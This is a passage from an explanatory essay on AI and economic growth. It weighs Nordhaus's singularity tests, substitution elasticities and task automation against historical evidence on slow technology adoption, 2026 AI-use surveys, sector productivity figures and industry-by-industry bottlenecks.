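The last test is evidence against the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If better computers had been transforming other industries unnoticed, those industries would have shown unexplained productivity gains, and in general they did not.

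Nordhaus published a revised version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2021. A forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists the paper's tests, including whether wages are rising faster and whether capital goods are getting very cheap. Wage growth was slowing, and the prices of capital goods outside computing were falling only slowly.

Newer data support most of his conclusions. Recent estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, collected by Jones and Tonetti, range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a result that was unclear is now evidence against a singularity. They put capital's share of private business income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 80% in about 2120. The share of income that goes to computers is falling, which is also evidence against a singularity.

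All these tests are slow to register change. Data up to 2023 come from before AI agents could do a day's work, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that any lasting effect of today's language models would probably take years to show up in output or productivity. A participant in the forum discussion noted that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data. The tests are good evidence that fifty years of better computers had not brought the economy close to runaway growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that can replace workers completely.

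### What the two sides disagree about

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints on growth. The optimists could accept the equations above and still expect an explosion, because the results depend on the elasticity, the speed of automation and whether some work is always done by humans.

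A low elasticity of substitution between tasks weakens the optimists' case less than it first appears to. It means that one task is a poor substitute for another, such as cooking for driving, but a machine could still replace a driver. Trammell and Korinek accept that capital and labour are poor substitutes today, and ask when AI will change that. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti take their value from studies of capital and labour, and the table above shows how much difference it makes to raise the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75.

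The larger disagreement is about how quickly tasks will be automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that need people doubles the limit on output, even if displaced workers don't move to other tasks. The limit therefore grows exponentially if each halving takes the same time, and faster if the halvings speed up. A halving takes about 41 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and 17 years at the computer industry's rate. Tadepalli estimates that in AI research, software progress alone halves the human share in under eight months.

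That last figure is far too fast for the whole economy because most work is unlike AI research, but a rate well above 4% is easy to imagine. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, described earlier, fast enough automation also overcomes weak links, but the model does not show whether automation will be that fast.

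Experience so far gives the sceptics some support. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and faster reading makes the others more valuable. He also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest for such cars.

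Robots could do many of the remaining tasks, such as rewiring an old building, though today's models still fail at most of the hardest real-robot tasks. Trammell and Korinek give a good reason to expect that robots will eventually succeed. Tasks that hold back the economy become more expensive as the rest of it grows, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. If machines that can do all human work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. This argument holds even if AI progresses slowly, but it doesn't show when such machines would be built.

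New products might also avoid an old bottleneck, as email did by removing the need for a postman to carry each message. Jones and Tonetti's model includes new ways of doing a task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a tractor, but keeps the list of tasks fixed. They found that adding new kinds of goods made the model much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions. The historical evidence is mixed, since spending on information technology rose as its prices fell, but computers' share of business income has shrunk since 2000.

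### Work that stays human

Some tasks may not be automated because people want humans to do them. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's suggestions of childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI. Jones and Tonetti give the example of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, which they think people will probably keep doing for at least several decades. Laws that require a licensed person to do a task could also prevent its automation, but governments can change them.

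If 5% of tasks always needed people, output would still rise a long way before those tasks held it back. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it would rise about 3.6-fold if displaced workers took no other work and about 72-fold if they all moved into the remaining tasks. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

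How much the remaining human tasks limit growth also depends on where they fall in production. If steelmaking needed a human inspector, a shortage of inspectors would limit the supply of steel and everything made from it, whereas a preference for human priests limits only the supply of religious services. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can build more machines without human labour, the stock of machines can grow very quickly even while consumer services still depend on people. Living standards would then rise far more slowly than industrial output, because they also depend on those services.

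## How quickly industries adopt what AI makes possible

An idea affects the economy in four steps. Invention is the discovery of a method, availability is the sale of a product that uses it, adoption is the product's use in real work, and the last step is a measurable change in output. Even a machine that could do every task in a hospital would not affect the hospital's output until the hospital adopted it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on the transformer, in November 2022. By late 2026 a quarter of American workplaces used AI, and economists still disagreed about whether it had raised national productivity. An intelligence explosion would speed up invention and probably availability, but adoption also depends on managers, regulators, builders and customers.

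### Forty years of electric motors

The economist Paul David described the best-known historical case of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

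Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of production, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes worked best in a new factory, and owners with a serviceable old one had little reason to build one quickly.

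Reorganisation of this kind can make productivity look worse before it looks better, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to redesign how it works. Measured output falls by about 10%, because the statistics count the goods sold but mostly omit the new routines, which are a valuable investment. If the routines later raise output by 15%, measured productivity jumps, though part of that gain is the return on the earlier investment. The paper estimated that counting the hidden investment accompanying computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

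Computers took a long time to show up in productivity figures. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up strongly in the mid-1990s. Fortune (2026) applies Solow's line to AI and reports a survey by the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, in which about 750 executives perceived larger gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations".

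That may be right, but a J-curve and a disappointing technology look the same in the early years, since both have costs and little extra output. Weak figures today are therefore consistent with a later boom but are not evidence for one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, because there are limits to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects.

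"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test such tools slowly.

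Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides expected AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet, and to remain a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrived. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether and when AI will be able to do the work, and less about how institutions handle today's tools.

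The first of critics' three main replies to the slow view is that AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed wires, generators and new buildings. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. Using existing devices removes one large delay, but not the one David described, since many factory owners had electricity for years before they rearranged their machines.

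The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave another reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee, without redesigning anything. An agent that can read the company's documents, join its meetings and follow ordinary instructions would fit into an existing job.

In David's terms, this is like replacing the steam engine and keeping the shafts, so the gains might be modest at first. But replacing workers cheaply could save a great deal even in an unchanged office, because pay is a large part of most firms' costs, while power was a small part of a factory's. Workers' compensation makes up 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This argument is strong if AI can do whole jobs, but today's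 models usually cannot.

AI can also help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, convert records, train staff and draft documents for regulators. These tasks take up much of the time and money in large computer projects, so automating them could make adoption much faster and cheaper. AI helps much less when a manager doesn't trust the system or a law forbids its use.

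### Who uses AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The latest figure is 25.0% of establishments, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, but this figure appears to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and got a figure of 69%. Gallup asks employees about their own use, and McKinsey asks companies about profits.

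| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, from Census data | Workplaces that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| St. Louis Fed | Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
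| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives who report an effect on productivity or employment over three years | about 10% |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. An earlier figure of 18% rises to roughly 32% when weighted by employment, according to JBizNews (2026). The bureau also changed its question in November 2025, from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones.

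AI use varies a good deal by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail in early May 2026, when the national figure was 19.8%. By December, AI use was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Agriculture, transport and construction lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data.

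Firms have started to adopt AI faster than they predicted. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter in six months, but it rose by only 14%, according to TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. If adoption continues at its pace since May, about three-quarters of a percentage point a month, half of American workplaces would use AI by late 2029, which would be far quicker than electrification.

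The comparison overstates AI adoption, however, because David's figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, while the Census counts any use of AI. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. By that rough measure of intensity, AI had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1899.

The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain, about half a percentage point a year, would be large for most technologies but is far below what models of explosive growth predict.

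AI companies' revenue, however, has roughly tripled each year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had passed $100 billion by July 2026. Customers are unlikely to pay that much for something useless. That revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output, but if it tripled every year for four more years, it would reach about 7% of today's world output. So within a few years, either this growth must slow sharply or AI will become a major part of the economy.

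Revenue also understates the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said how much money they would want to give up chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth far more to users than the companies earn from them, and national output excludes that difference.

### The productivity figures

American output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered to about its long-run average. In the third quarter alone the annual rate was 4.9%, but single quarters are unreliable, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%.

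The improvement is concentrated in a few industries. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a calculation by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research, who grouped information, professional services and finance, the three sectors that use AI most.

| Part of the private economy | Share of output | Growth in output per worker, 2005–2022 | Growth since the end of 2022 |
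|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI-heavy sectors | about 25% | 2.2% a year | about 5% a year |
| Everything else | about 75% | 0.9% a year | 1.4% a year |

Weighted by output, these figures imply that the three sectors account for about two-thirds of the acceleration, though they employ only about 15% of workers. Output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That sector, which has only 1.8% of American jobs, was already growing by an average of 7.7% a year from 2010 to 2026.

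Information-sector output rose 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell 10%, so output per job rose by half, but AI may not be the main cause. About a quarter of that increase comes from the smaller workforce, and some companies were cutting people they had hired during the pandemic. A Financial Times analysis cited in the Human Resources Director article found that the rise began in 2022, well before today's agents. It also found hardly any similar rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same models.

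Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects older causes. The International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Fed research that attributes much of the pickup to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. However, Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

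For now, AI affects the economy mainly through companies' spending on building it. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of national output. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs relative to the industry's trend. This spending raises output in construction and electrical equipment, but it does not show whether the data centres' customers have become more productive.

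### Four industries, step by step

Faster invention would help most where the remaining steps are short. Software, drug development, construction and law differ greatly in this respect.

| Industry | Delay that AI could shorten | Delay that AI could not easily shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing, testing and updating code | Customers' security checks and changes to their own routines |
| Drug development | Finding and designing possible drugs | Trials that follow what happens to patients |
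| Construction | Drawings, cost estimates and permit applications | Permit decisions, equipment deliveries and work on site |
| Law | Research, drafting and document review | Court timetables and lawyers' liability for mistakes |

**Software** improvements can spread fastest. A developer can write one in the morning and send it to every user by the evening, without building a factory or running a trial. Business customers can take longer to adopt a new system. A bank that buys a better payments system has to check its security, run it alongside the old one and retrain its staff. AI could do much of the checking and conversion, but the bank will still want to watch the new system handle real payments for a while before it switches off the old one.

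**Drug development** has one of the longest delays. Suppose it takes five years to find and prepare a promising compound, seven years to test it in people and one year for the regulator to decide. If AI made the first stage instant, the total would fall from 13 years to eight. A larger gain might come from choosing better compounds. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so raising that to one in five would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials, even if no trial ended sooner.

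Covid vaccines show that institutions can complete the later steps much faster in an emergency. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it that December. Companies ran stages of testing at the same time, governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was so widespread that trials produced results quickly. A drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would still need years of observation. Chan and colleagues add that even a finished vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time.

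**Construction** faces several delays. AI could check a drawing against the building code in minutes and prepare a complete permit application the same day, but the planning committee might still meet once a month, neighbours could object, and the electrical equipment might take a year or more to arrive. Concrete normally takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Many builders are very small firms, and growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Since buildings last for decades, even a much better method would affect only the few built or renovated each year.

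**Law** is slow to adopt AI mostly because of rules about responsibility. An AI system can draft a contract or search thousands of documents in minutes, but a licensed lawyer has to sign a court filing and answer for any errors in it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Checking every reference uses up some of the time that AI saves, although better models need less checking. Waits for court dates are harder to shorten, and cheaper drafting could lengthen them by bringing in more cases. Governments could reduce these delays by letting AI advise clients directly or by adding judges. Many people already ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

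### Opposition to data centres

AI companies also face the construction industry's delays, because every new customer needs computing power from data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite The Economist. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. In November, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

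The cancellations so far are small compared with global capital spending on AI, which Lichtenberg puts at more than $1 trillion for 2026 alone, about twelve times the value of the projects cancelled in three years. Companies can often build elsewhere, but moving a project takes time, and they use the easiest sites first. Delays would also weaken the economic feedback loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. Unlike most technical obstacles, which shrink as AI improves, this opposition could grow as the industry expands.

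### Forecasts, and what broad gains would look like

Economists' forecasts differ partly because they assume different rates of adoption. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated AI's effect on American productivity over ten years by multiplying two numbers:

4.6% of work affected × 14.4% average cost saving ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu's estimate already assumes that adoption takes time. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of work, but that firms would find it profitable to use it for only 23% of that work within ten years. If they used it for all of that work, the productivity gain would be about 2.9%. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that widespread adoption would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in total. Both estimates came before AI agents could do a day's work, so Acemoglu's 20% figure now looks too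 low.

Adoption could also come in bursts. Goldman's economists now expect AI to displace about one in 11 workers, and they think companies will probably wait for a recession before making most of the cuts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If so, several years with few job cuts would be poor evidence that adoption had stalled. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives reported little near-term change in total employment but a shift from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones.

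In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May 2026 about a more demanding milestone, when AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If these forecasts are right, the large economic effects of replacing whole professions would be decades away. But superforecasters have been too cautious about AI's commercial growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that in the first seven months of the year.

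National productivity would be a poor first sign that AI was transforming many sectors at once, because a boom in one sector can raise the average. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six of 59 sectors accounted for nearly all of the acceleration in American productivity growth between 1995 and 2000.

A better test would compare each industry with its own past. A reasonable threshold would be for most industries, in several countries, to raise output per hour at least two percentage points a year faster than their earlier trend for three years. Output would also have to grow, because cutting staff can raise productivity for a while without increasing output. Productivity growth has risen by about 2.8 points in the three AI-heavy American sectors, which passes the two-point mark, but by only half a point in the rest of the private economy. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%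 over the past year. A sustained rise in construction or hospital care would be especially informative, because both depend on physical work, permits or licences, and better software alone would be hard-pressed to explain it.
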